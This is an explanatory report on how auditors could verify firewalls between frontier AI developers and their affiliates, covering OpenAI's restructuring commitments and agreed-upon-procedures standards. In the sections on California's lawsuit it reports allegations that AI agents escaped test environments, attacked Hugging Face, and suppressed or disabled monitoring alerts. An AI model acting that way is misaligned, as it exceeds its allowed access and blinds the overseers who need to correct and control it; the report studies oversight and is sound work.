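# Verifying organisational firewalls between frontier AI developers and affiliated commercial companies

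## What is being separated, and why an outsider would check

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of these developers are affiliated with other organisations, such as a parent that sells advertising and cloud services, a sister company with the same owner, or a nonprofit that appoints the board. A developer may promise to keep its safety work (the computing power, staff, research and decisions that bear on whether a model is dangerous) separate from an affiliate's commercial business. An organisational firewall is the set of rules and controls that define this separation by limiting which people, resources, information and instructions may pass between the two organisations. An outside auditor can test the promise against records, mainly through agreed-upon procedures, in which the auditor performs checks fixed in advance and reports the factual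 results without giving an opinion.

Definitions of "frontier" differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Illinois, California and New York instead set a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law defines a "large" frontier developer as one whose revenue "together with its affiliates" exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. A small laboratory with a rich parent therefore has the same duties as a large one.

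### Which companies count as affiliates

Under the usual legal definition, an affiliate is any company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, directly or through intermediaries. California banking law, for example, defines it this way (*Financial Code section 1470*, on Public.Law). A test of separation needs a wider definition that covers any company linked to the developer by ownership, common control or shared leadership, because a chief executive who runs two companies can carry an instruction from one to the other without owning a share in either.

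The simplest pair is a parent company and a subsidiary it controls, usually by holding more than half of the votes. Google DeepMind, for example, is part of Google, according to a survey of company structures by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Sister companies have the same owner but no stake in each other. Elon Musk controlled the AI company xAI and led the rocket company SpaceX, so the two were close to being sisters until SpaceX announced that it had acquired xAI, according to the law firm Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter February 2026* (2026). The deal made xAI a subsidiary of SpaceX, so a firewall written for the old arrangement would have needed rewriting.

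A controlling nonprofit is an unusual parent because its power need not match its share of the equity. The OpenAI Foundation holds about 26% of OpenAI Group, the company that builds ChatGPT, yet it alone appoints the company's directors, as the news site Transformer explains in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Anthropic has a looser arrangement, in which a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company can select a growing share of its board, and eventually the majority.

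The definitions differ on shared leadership. Under the accounting rule on related parties, the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 24 Related Party Disclosures*, two companies are not related simply because they have a director or senior manager in common. They are related if the person who controls one of them is also a senior manager of the other, and the rule directs accountants to the substance of a relationship over its legal form. California's campaign-finance regulator takes a broader approach. A draft of the FPPC's *Regulation 18438.5* (2023) lists common funds and shared offices or employees among the signs that two businesses have the same management. An auditor of a firewall has good reason to prefer the broader approach, since a shared director or office is itself a channel between the two organisations. At OpenAI, every director of the nonprofit except one also sits on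 the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of advocates who track the company's restructuring.

Under the accounting rule, being a supplier or customer does not make a company an affiliate, even if one business depends on the other to survive. Suppliers that also own a stake are harder to classify. The US competition regulator, the FTC, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It counted more than $20 billion of investment by the cloud companies, each of which also builds its own AI models. Microsoft holds 27% of OpenAI Group, which has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud. No general definition will settle whether the firewall should separate a company in that position from the developer, so the firewall's rules have to name it. A customer can also have ties to the developer beyond buying from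 it. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined both OpenAI boards in 2026 run companies that are large OpenAI customers.

### What a separation should prevent

The most obvious harm is that a developer diverts safety resources to products. No well-documented case at an AI developer has become public. The closest evidence is a recommendation in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) that OpenAI "rebuild lost safety team capacity", but a team can also lose capacity through resignations. Suppose a developer has 10,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models), 300 safety staff and one commercial affiliate, which sells software built on the developer's models. In the month before a product launch, the affiliate's engineers run their jobs on accelerators reserved for safety research, and 20 of the safety staff spend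 their days fixing the product. The diversion would show up only in the usage logs and the staff's calendars, because the budget and the organisation chart would not change.

A California lawsuit alleges that commercial pressure affected safety decisions at OpenAI. The state sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI kept testing models with advanced hacking abilities in an environment it had reason to distrust, until AI agents (programs that act with little human direction) broke out in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Not For Private Gain adds that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity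 to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. It also reports that agents crashed an internal server on 4 July and that the company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

No court has tested these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The alleged pressure also came from inside the developer, and a firewall between developer and affiliate does little to prevent a developer from rushing its own work.

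Pressure is also awkward for an auditor because it can work without a transfer between the companies. The IASB's standard gives the example of a parent that instructs its subsidiary not to do research and development, which leaves an auditor no transfer to count.

Unreleased models and hazardous research can also reach the affiliate. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Microsoft has access to the company's models through 2032, and to its pre-release research until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. The FTC found more generally that the partnerships give cloud companies sensitive technical information that others may not be able to get. These are contractual rights, and nobody has shown that they led to harm. In a hypothetical harmful case, an engineer at the affiliate copies a new model from shared storage before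 the safety staff have finished testing whether it can break into computer networks, and builds it into a product. Early copies may be more dangerous than the released model. California alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes protections while it trains and experiments, and adds them for the public version.

### Permitted flows

Hardly any firewall forbids all contact. The affiliate in the example exists to sell products built on the developer's models, and it cannot do that without receiving something. A workable firewall therefore lists its permitted flows, the transfers that the rules allow, such as a paid service under a written contract. For the invented developer the list might begin like this:

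| What crosses | Permitted | Not permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | The affiliate rents accelerators outside the safety reserve, under a written contract | The affiliate runs jobs on reserved accelerators |
| Staff | A safety researcher takes a job at the affiliate, with recorded approval | The affiliate's managers give tasks to safety staff |
| Models and research | The affiliate pays for access to released models | The affiliate receives a copy of an unreleased model |
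| Decisions | The affiliate reports customers' problems to safety staff | The affiliate's managers help decide whether a model is safe to release |

The auditor then compares what happened with the list. The auditor would report even one free afternoon on a reserved machine, but need not report paid rentals of unreserved accelerators, even a thousand of them. Payment does not decide whether a transfer needs reporting. The IASB's definition of a related-party transaction covers any transfer of resources, services or obligations "regardless of whether a price is charged", and its examples (leases, licences, guarantees, transfers of research) make a decent checklist for anyone drafting the rules.

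This approach has two weaknesses. First, an auditor can call an unlisted flow a violation only if the rules forbid everything not on the list, so someone has to decide in advance how to treat unlisted flows. Second, a developer can pass any test by writing a generous list, so readers need to see the list as well as the result, which is not always possible. For example, OpenAI Group must supply its controlling nonprofit with staff and resources free of charge under a Support and Services Agreement. This is clearly a permitted flow, but the agreement is not public.

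### The case against strict separation

A safety team that cannot access the newest models will study old ones, and a team that never sees how customers use a product will miss failures that appear only in use. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of models, hardware and governance, and that judging one component in isolation leads to wrong conclusions. A strict firewall makes that interaction hard for a safety team to see.

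A body that is separate on paper also needs money and staff to do its work. OpenAI argued in 2024 that it had to restructure so that the for-profit company's success could leave the nonprofit "well funded" and "better sustained". But when Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was later asked in court whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not, and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

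People can have access to a model or a dataset without taking orders from those who sell it. Brundage and colleagues propose such arrangements for auditors, for instance letting a few members of the team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. OpenAI took a step towards this in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, the agreements give access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as ITPro reports in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These evaluations have only begun, and they test models and safeguards, not organisational separation. But if outsiders can work with such material under fixed terms, a separated safety team could too.

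This reply seems right for models and product data but weaker for money. A contract can fix a safety team's budget for some years, which protects it from the next product launch. But if the money comes from sales, a bad enough year will eventually affect the safety team, whatever the access rules.

### Who would rely on a check

Regulators have the most immediate use for an outside check. In October 2025 the California Attorney General's Office announced concessions by OpenAI meant to keep charitable assets to their purpose and to give safety priority, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). A year later the same office complained in its lawsuit that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. Such a regulator has little means of checking whether the company keeps its promise. Illinois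 now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audit covers compliance with the state's act, not promises of separation. California considered a similar duty, to start in 2030, but dropped it before passing its own law, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show.

A controlling nonprofit needs the check because its directors are few and busy. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the nonprofit's board committee that can halt a model's release, consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. Investors have money at stake on both sides of the firewall. Someone who owns shares in the developer but not in its sister company would want to know if the sister were using the developer's chips without paying. Employees would benefit from a fixed standard. California protects staff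 at frontier developers who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the state's act, and with a published list of permitted flows, they could at least tell when the company had broken its own rules.

The public has mostly had to take developers at their word. The Future of Life Institute judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI are an unreliable guide to practice. Outsiders without inside access can check only some commitments. When Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 of OpenAI's restructuring commitments, it could mark eight only as "presumed compliant", in most cases because there was no public evidence either way. Much of the missing evidence is confidential for good reasons, which is Brundage and colleagues' main argument for auditors who can see records of compute allocation and governance that the public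 cannot.

The checker has to be truly independent of the company it checks. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access like an employee's. Tom's Guide, in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, notes that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group.

Accounting firms sell agreed-upon procedures reports on AI. Sensiba's marketing page *AI Accuracy*, for example, offers them for the accuracy and governance of AI systems. But no AI developer appears to have published one on its separation from an affiliate. A web search and a news search in November 2026 found none, but this is thin evidence, and a company could commission a report and keep it private.

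## What developers have promised so far

OpenAI's promises to two state governments are the most useful to examine because they are numbered, signed and public. They date from October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose), under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could contest the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object after what his office described as a year and a half of investigation, including long negotiations.

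The terms are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, which the California Attorney General's Office (2025) published in full. Delaware's attorney general issued a parallel Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain (2026) matched the 20 commitments in the two documents paragraph by paragraph. The commitments to keep both headquarters in California and to hold charitable assets there have no counterpart in the Delaware statement.

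Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum without the other's written consent. The memorandum sets no fines and requires no regular audits. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review major changes, such as a new controlling owner. For the safety clauses, he relies on his ordinary powers to investigate and on meetings. Senior company managers must be available for these meetings every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year.

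### Who decides about safety

Clause 8 says the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most of the work that people do) benefits all of humanity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the rule does not cover other issues, such as lobbying, where profit and mission can also conflict.

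This promise is hard to test because nobody can inspect what a director considered, but an auditor can inspect the papers the directors were given. If the papers for a meeting on whether a model was safe to release included a sales forecast, that would be worth reporting, though it would not prove that the forecast influenced anyone.

Clause 8 also leaves out most of the people who make day-to-day safety decisions. It is about directors and members of the safety committee, not the engineer who decides whether to stop a test. Not For Private Gain argues that the states' agreements cover the kind of choices that OpenAI's employees made before the Hugging Face attack, such as whether and how to supervise an unreleased model, but the wording supports that reading only indirectly.

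Clauses 9 to 11 set up a check on the company's board. The Safety and Security Committee must belong to the Foundation, and a contract between the two organisations must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he may attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information regularly given to its directors. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds.

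The scope of the approval right is unclear. The memorandum ties it to OpenAI's practice before the restructuring, and ties the committee's wider authority to a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI has not published. OpenAI also promised to give the attorney general the contract, so a copy should exist outside the company. Not For Private Gain, however, found that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the contractual right, including whether it remains in place.

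It is also unclear what the committee can do before a model is ready for release. Halting a release would not prevent damage during testing, such as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The committee may well be able to stop a test or a training run, since its remit includes model development and it can require other safeguards. An auditor would need to see the contract and the 2024 resolution to find out.

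### What the company owes the nonprofit

A firewall between the two organisations would defeat the purpose of clause 13. The Support and Services Agreement covers whatever the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, which can include advanced research, AI models and the company's employees. If the two sides disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, and the company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. OpenAI has therefore promised that a separate body will make certain final decisions and that the company will equip that body for its work, but it has not promised to keep the two organisations separate.

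The memorandum does not reserve any resources for safety work inside the company. It omits OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety research and sets no minimum for safety staff. It would cover a decision to move half of OpenAI Group's safety researchers to product work only if that decision counted as a "safety and security" issue. The directors would then have to justify the decision by the mission alone. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and OpenAI has not defined the term publicly.

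Clause 13 also complicates the committee's independence, because analysts borrowed from OpenAI Group would be reviewing their own employer, and most would presumably expect to return to their old jobs. The company only has to supply what the Foundation reasonably requires, so if the Foundation asks for nothing, the committee can go without staff while the company keeps its promise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the company published in October 2026, therefore goes too far in claiming that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly.

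### Directors who serve on both boards

Clause 14 required that, within a year of the restructuring, at least one Foundation director besides the safety committee's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI met this requirement about six weeks before the deadline, on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and safety committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Two of the Foundation's 11 directors now have no seat on the company's board, which *OpenAI Report Card* calls the bare minimum.

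The promise is ambiguous because it requires a "current" Foundation director to serve only there, and Christiano joined more than ten months after the parties signed. On a strict reading, one of the directors in office at signing should have given up a seat at the company. *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement, which is the more natural reading, but an auditor would want the meaning settled before starting the check.

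The overlap matters because the Foundation controls the company mainly by appointing and removing its directors. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that this power would be meaningless if the directors who hold it are loyal mainly to the company. Clause 8 reduces the conflict on safety, at least in law, because it gives the company's directors the same single duty to the mission that they have at the Foundation. A director who sits on both boards also knows more about the business than an outsider. But the clause cannot remove any loyalty a director feels to longtime colleagues, and outside safety matters the company's directors may put profit first.

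Other shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's 26% stake makes this difficult. If each share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed the removal, about nine tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it.

The Foundation's finances create a pressure that separating the boards would not remove. It holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which takes effect if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions on whether to release a model. The concern is reasonable, but the Foundation's 26% stake already ties its wealth to the company's success, and the warrant adds to that.

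Two further clauses deal with directors' conflicts of interest. Clause 16 requires OpenAI to have "robust" governance guidelines and conflict policies, and requires its board to set up three committees made up only of independent directors. Under clause 15, the board itself largely decides which directors are independent. By September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly confirmed that the committees existed or disclosed the details of its conflict policy.

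*OpenAI Report Card* gives an example of a deal such a policy would have to handle. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo all hold personal equity in Cerebras, according to the scorecard, which calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes alone do not show that anyone broke the policy. Many conflict policies allow such a deal if the people concerned disclose their interest and stay out of the vote. The register of interests and the minutes would show whether they did.

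Clause 21 requires yearly training for directors who sit on both boards, so that they understand their duties are to the mission. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training. An auditor could confirm attendance in an hour, but would learn very little from it about the directors' loyalty to the mission.

### How the first year went

In its September 2026 assessment, Not For Private Gain rated three of the 20 commitments "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the independent majority on the company's board. The group had opposed the restructuring, and it based its ratings on public evidence.

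The best evidence that the safety committee uses its powers is Kolter's sworn testimony in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's leadership. He said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had delayed other models. He also reported no pushback from the company. Kolter is the person best placed to know, but the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has asked for little.

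The evidence on staffing is weaker for OpenAI. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and had no chief executive by September. The hires that Not For Private Gain could find were for grant-making and general operations, not oversight. The committee may still have staff, since OpenAI could have lent it some without announcing it. OpenAI has not published a list of the people assigned to the committee, which would settle the matter.

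OpenAI says that the oversight works and that it is improving its safeguards. The OpenAI Foundation says the committee governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The company said the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it is not public whether the committee knew of the earlier escapes from test environments. OpenAI also promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and significantly more resources for stopping misbehaviour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In November, OpenAI began admitting the four outside evaluators, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

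OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, to decide when a model is safe to release. The version in force in September 2026 dates from April 2025, before the company's restructuring, so it does not reflect that the safety committee belongs to the Foundation. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would update the framework.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain considers the second policy weaker, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, whereas the older one also covers models that only OpenAI's own staff use. But breaking the newer policy exposes the company to penalties under California law. Anyone checking whether OpenAI follows "its safety framework" would therefore need to know which of the two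 policies is meant.

Clause 17 also requires the company to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. It had published no report by September 2026, and a news search covering the weeks after 10 October found none, though OpenAI could have posted one without attracting press coverage. The memorandum gives no date for the first report, so even checking whether it was late would require an agreed deadline.

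### Whether California's lawsuit relies on the memorandum

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, less than three weeks after the memorandum's first anniversary. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit makes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither claim is for breach of the memorandum, and the complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention it.

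The memorandum's signed promise about safety could still matter as evidence, because the California Attorney General's Office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The complaint also raises an issue related to clause 18, in which OpenAI promised the office "timely information about its operations". The state alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, although the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so.

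Bonta also alleges, citing OpenAI's own disclosure, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, an auditor could not assume that OpenAI's logs were complete, even if every employee was honest.

California has asked the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, including the Foundation that was supposed to oversee the company. A court order could require the outside checks that the memorandum lacks, but the case has only started.

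Some campaigners want Bonta to reopen the memorandum. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, called on him to examine whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum provide independent oversight, in a statement published by the Economic Security Project. The suit's two claims do not directly raise that question.

### The contact rules between xAI and Cursor

xAI had a rule closer to an actual wall, though it served a different purpose. In May 2026, ahead of an acquisition, an instruction limited contact between xAI and Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Its aim was to comply with antitrust law, not to protect safety work.

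Two companies that plan to merge remain legally separate until the deal closes. Until then, they may usually prepare for the merger and exchange the information needed to value it, but they may not start running their businesses together or freely share secrets such as future prices and product plans. US lawyers call these violations "gun-jumping". A rule written to prevent gun-jumping protects competition, so it would restrict what two sales managers could tell each other about pricing but would not necessarily stop a safety researcher from being reassigned to a product.

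Cursor's staff were already in xAI's offices when the instruction went out. People who share an office can discuss plans over lunch without leaving a record, so an auditor who checked only emails and file transfers could find full compliance even while information moved freely. Seating plans and door-badge records would at least show who had the opportunity to share information in person.

The acquisition then removed the legal reason for the rule. Once a deal closes, antitrust law generally treats the two companies as a single business, and they may share plans and staff freely. A firewall written for safety should therefore specify what happens to it if ownership changes.

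### From promises to criteria

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Most of OpenAI's promises need rewording before anyone can verify them. For example, an auditor cannot test whether a conflict policy is "robust", but can test whether a director with a stake in a supplier voted on its contract. The testable version usually covers less than the original promise, since a board could, for instance, keep every sales figure out of its papers and still think about sales.

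The table lists a suggested criterion (a stated benchmark) for five of the promises. The undefined terms in the last column matter as much as the criteria, because whoever defines them largely decides what the auditor will find.

| Promise | Testable criterion | Record that would show it | Term still undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety (clause 8) | Papers for each safety decision give a reason based on the mission and contain no sales or profit figures | Board and committee papers, minutes | "Safety and security issues" |
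| The safety committee has an approval right (clause 9) | The committee approved each model on the release list before its release date | Release log, dated committee decisions, the contract that grants the right | "Effective approval right" |
| The company supplies the Foundation with staff and resources (clause 13) | The company met each written request free of charge, or the Foundation's board ruled on the dispute | Requests, staff assignments, invoices, board resolutions | "Reasonable services and resources" |
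| A second director serves only the Foundation (clause 14) | One year after the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, held no seat on the company's board | Registers of directors for both organisations | "Current" director |
| OpenAI has conflict-of-interest policies (clause 16) | Every director with a personal stake in a contracting company disclosed it and did not vote on the contract | Register of interests, contract list, voting records | "Robust" |

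## How an agreed-upon procedures engagement works

An auditor can check criteria like these under either of two standards for agreed-upon procedures (AUP) engagements. The international standard is the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), or ISRS 4400. The IAASB sets auditing standards and is separate from the IASB, whose accounting rule defines related parties. The American standard is AT-C section 215, issued by the AICPA, the professional body for accountants in the United States. The AICPA replaced the section's text with SSAE No. 19, and AICPA & CIMA's *SSAE No. 19* (2023) describes the main changes. The new American text covers reports dated from 15 July 2021, and the international standard covers engagements whose terms the parties agreed from January 2022.

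Neither standard limits the work to financial information. The IAASB's examples include airline passenger numbers, greenhouse gas emissions and the destruction of counterfeit goods, so an auditor could apply the same method to staff lists and computing logs.

The Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) describes four roles in an engagement: the auditor, the engaging party that hires the auditor, the responsible party that is responsible for what the auditor checks, and the intended users who read the report. One organisation can fill several roles. If a developer hires an auditor to check its own firewall, it is both the engaging party and the responsible party. If a state attorney general hires the auditor instead, the developer is only the responsible party.

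The affiliate also needs a role, because it holds some of the records, such as the list of its employees. The international standard allows more than one responsible party, and naming both companies would make clear which one is responsible for which records.

### Accepting the engagement

The auditor first has to understand the purpose of the engagement. Under the international standard, an auditor who knows of facts that make the proposed procedures inappropriate for that purpose must turn the work down. Suppose the invented developer wants to show that its safety staff work only on safety, and asks the auditor to inspect only the organisation chart. An auditor who has heard that 20 of those staff are fixing a product would have to refuse or ask for other procedures, but one who hasn't heard this could accept. The rule therefore gives little protection against a developer that keeps quiet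 about its problems.

The IAASB gives three examples of warning signs: someone has chosen the procedures to bias readers, the subject matter is unreliable, or a different kind of engagement would serve the readers better. Unreliable records could be an obstacle at an AI developer, given California's allegation about suppressed monitoring alerts at OpenAI.

The auditor must also expect to get the necessary information, so here both the developer and the affiliate should agree in writing to open their records. The auditor must be able to describe the procedures and findings objectively, and the engaging party must acknowledge that the procedures suit the engagement's purpose. The American conditions are similar, except that the engaging party can agree to the procedures later.

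### Agreeing the procedures

The parties usually record the terms in an engagement letter. Under the international standard, the terms include the subject and purpose, the intended users, the nature, timing and extent of the procedures, and the engaging party's acknowledgement that the procedures are appropriate. This acknowledgement matters because the auditor will state in the report that they make no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate. If the agreed procedures cover only daytime use of the reserved accelerators, and the affiliate runs its jobs at night, the auditor can do the work correctly and still miss all of them.

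Almost anyone may write the procedures. *How Has a New Auditing Standard Given Auditors More Flexibility*, a page by the accounting firm Belfint, lists the auditor, the engaging party, another party or a combination of them, and adds that a law, regulation or contract may prescribe the procedures. An attorney general could therefore draft the procedures for checking a developer's firewall even if the developer paid for the work.

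An auditor who writes the procedures also helps to judge whether they are suitable. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's ethics division saw no real threat to independence in this, because the engaging party has to agree that the procedures suit the purpose. That is reasonable when the engaging party is a regulator, but when it is the developer, only the developer and the auditor it pays judge the procedures.

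Before SSAE No. 19, intended users in the United States had more say over the procedures. The journal gives the example of a landlord who hires an auditor to report on the maintenance costs that tenants share. Tenants who were to use the report had to agree in advance that the procedures were sufficient. Now only the landlord has to acknowledge that they are suitable. Similarly, a developer can commission a public report based on procedures that no regulator, employee or investor has seen beforehand. The IAASB's guidance includes optional ways to involve readers, such as sending them the planned procedures or asking for their acknowledgement.

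Procedures can also change after the work starts. Under the international standard, the parties must agree on amended terms each time. EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019) explains that the looser American rule requires them to agree only on the nature and purpose of the engagement at the outset. They may develop the specific procedures as the work goes on, as long as the engaging party acknowledges them in writing before the auditor issues the report.

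This flexibility is useful at an AI developer because the parties may not know what a job log contains until the auditor has opened one. It also lets a developer that sees an awkward early result ask for a different procedure. The international standard allows, but does not require, the auditor to list in the report any original procedures that the parties changed or that the auditor could not perform, with the reasons. A regulator that wanted this list could require it in the terms of the engagement.

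### Writing a procedure that anyone could repeat

A finding must be a fact that someone else could check. The IAASB expects different auditors to get equivalent results from the same procedure. Words such as "adequate" and "effective" don't meet this standard, because auditors may disagree about whether a control is adequate. The IAASB gives "material", "significant" and "reasonable" as examples of words that people interpret differently. It also warns against "certify", "verify" and "assurance", which could make a reader think the auditor had given an opinion. Verbs such as "compare", "inspect", "trace" and "recalculate" are usually safe.

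The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States, gives examples of unsuitable procedures in an older text, *AT Section 201*. One is evaluating another party's competence or objectivity. Merely reading a claim does not count as a procedure either, so an auditor could not read the developer's statement that its firewall works and report that as a finding.

"Confirm that safety staff are independent" is a bad procedure on several counts. It calls for a judgement about people's objectivity, and it does not specify whom they should be independent of, in what respect or on what date. "Confirm" is on the IAASB's list of acceptable verbs, so the trouble lies in the rest of the sentence. For the invented developer, three narrower procedures could replace it:

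| Record | Selection rule | What the auditor does | What counts as an exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's personnel system and the affiliate's staff list, both as of 30 June 2026 | All 300 safety staff | Compares the name of each person's manager with the affiliate's staff list | A safety employee whose manager is on the affiliate's list |
| The developer's task-tracking system, April to June 2026, and the affiliate's staff list for those months | Every task assigned to a safety employee | Compares the name of the person who created each task with the affiliate's staff list | A task created by someone on the affiliate's list, unless it has the label "customer problem" |
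| Signed bonus agreements for 2026 | Every tenth name on the safety staff list, in order of employee number (30 people) | Inspects the performance measures in each agreement | An agreement with a measure that names the affiliate's sales, profits or launch dates |

The records can show who manages the safety staff, who gives them work and what earns them a bonus. None of the three procedures would detect a spoken request, and the third leaves 270 bonus agreements unread.

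The exemption for customer problems shows how hard it is to remove all judgement from the procedure. Reports of customer problems are a permitted flow, so the procedure has to allow tasks labelled as such. But a manager at the affiliate could put that label on any task. The auditor could read each task to check that it describes a customer's problem, but two auditors might disagree about whether it does. It would be better to require a customer's ticket number on each of these tasks, which the auditor could check against the affiliate's support system.

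The parties may also agree a threshold below which the auditor reports no exception. Without one, according to the PCAOB, the auditor reports every finding, however small. Suppose the auditor is counting the time safety staff spend on the affiliate's work, and the parties agree to ignore anything under an hour per person per day. If 20 people each spent 50 minutes a day on the affiliate's product for 20 working days, the total would be about 333 hours, but the report would show no exceptions.

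### Carrying out the procedures

The auditor performs the agreed procedures and need not go beyond them. Few accountants can read the job logs of a computing cluster, so a firewall engagement would probably need an engineer's help. The international standard, ISRS 4400, permits the use of such an expert, but the auditor must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, agree the scope of the expert's work and remain solely responsible for the findings. The IAASB (2026) has since made narrow amendments to the standard, following the international ethics board's project on external experts. The standard also allows the auditor to be someone other than an accountant, provided that equally demanding quality-control rules apply, so an organisation that evaluates AI models could in principle do the work.

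Under the PCAOB's text, the developer's internal auditors may gather data and prepare schedules for the outside auditor, but the outside auditor must perform the procedures and may not adopt the internal auditors' findings as his or her own. For example, an employee of the developer could export the task list, but the outside auditor would have to compare the names.

An auditor may notice something that no procedure covers. While comparing managers' names, for example, the auditor might see a message asking someone to delete the task history for June. When there are signs of fraud, lawbreaking or misleading information, the international standard leaves the response to the auditor's professional judgement. Law or ethical rules may require the auditor to tell an authority, or a duty of confidentiality may forbid it. Readers of the report might therefore not hear about the message. The terms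 of the engagement could name an official whom the auditor must tell.

The auditor also keeps a record of the work. The IAASB suggests recording the date and unique number of each document. For an interview, the record could include the date, the questions, and the person's name and job. If the auditor keeps the task numbers and a copy of both staff lists, a second auditor can repeat the comparison. Spoken answers are harder to check later, so the auditor may ask for them in writing. At the end of the work, American auditors must also request a letter from the engaging party containing its formal statements about the engagement.

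### Reporting the findings

An auditor might report the first procedure in the table above as follows. The layout comes from the example reports in the international standard, and the facts are invented.

| Procedure | Finding |
| --- | --- |
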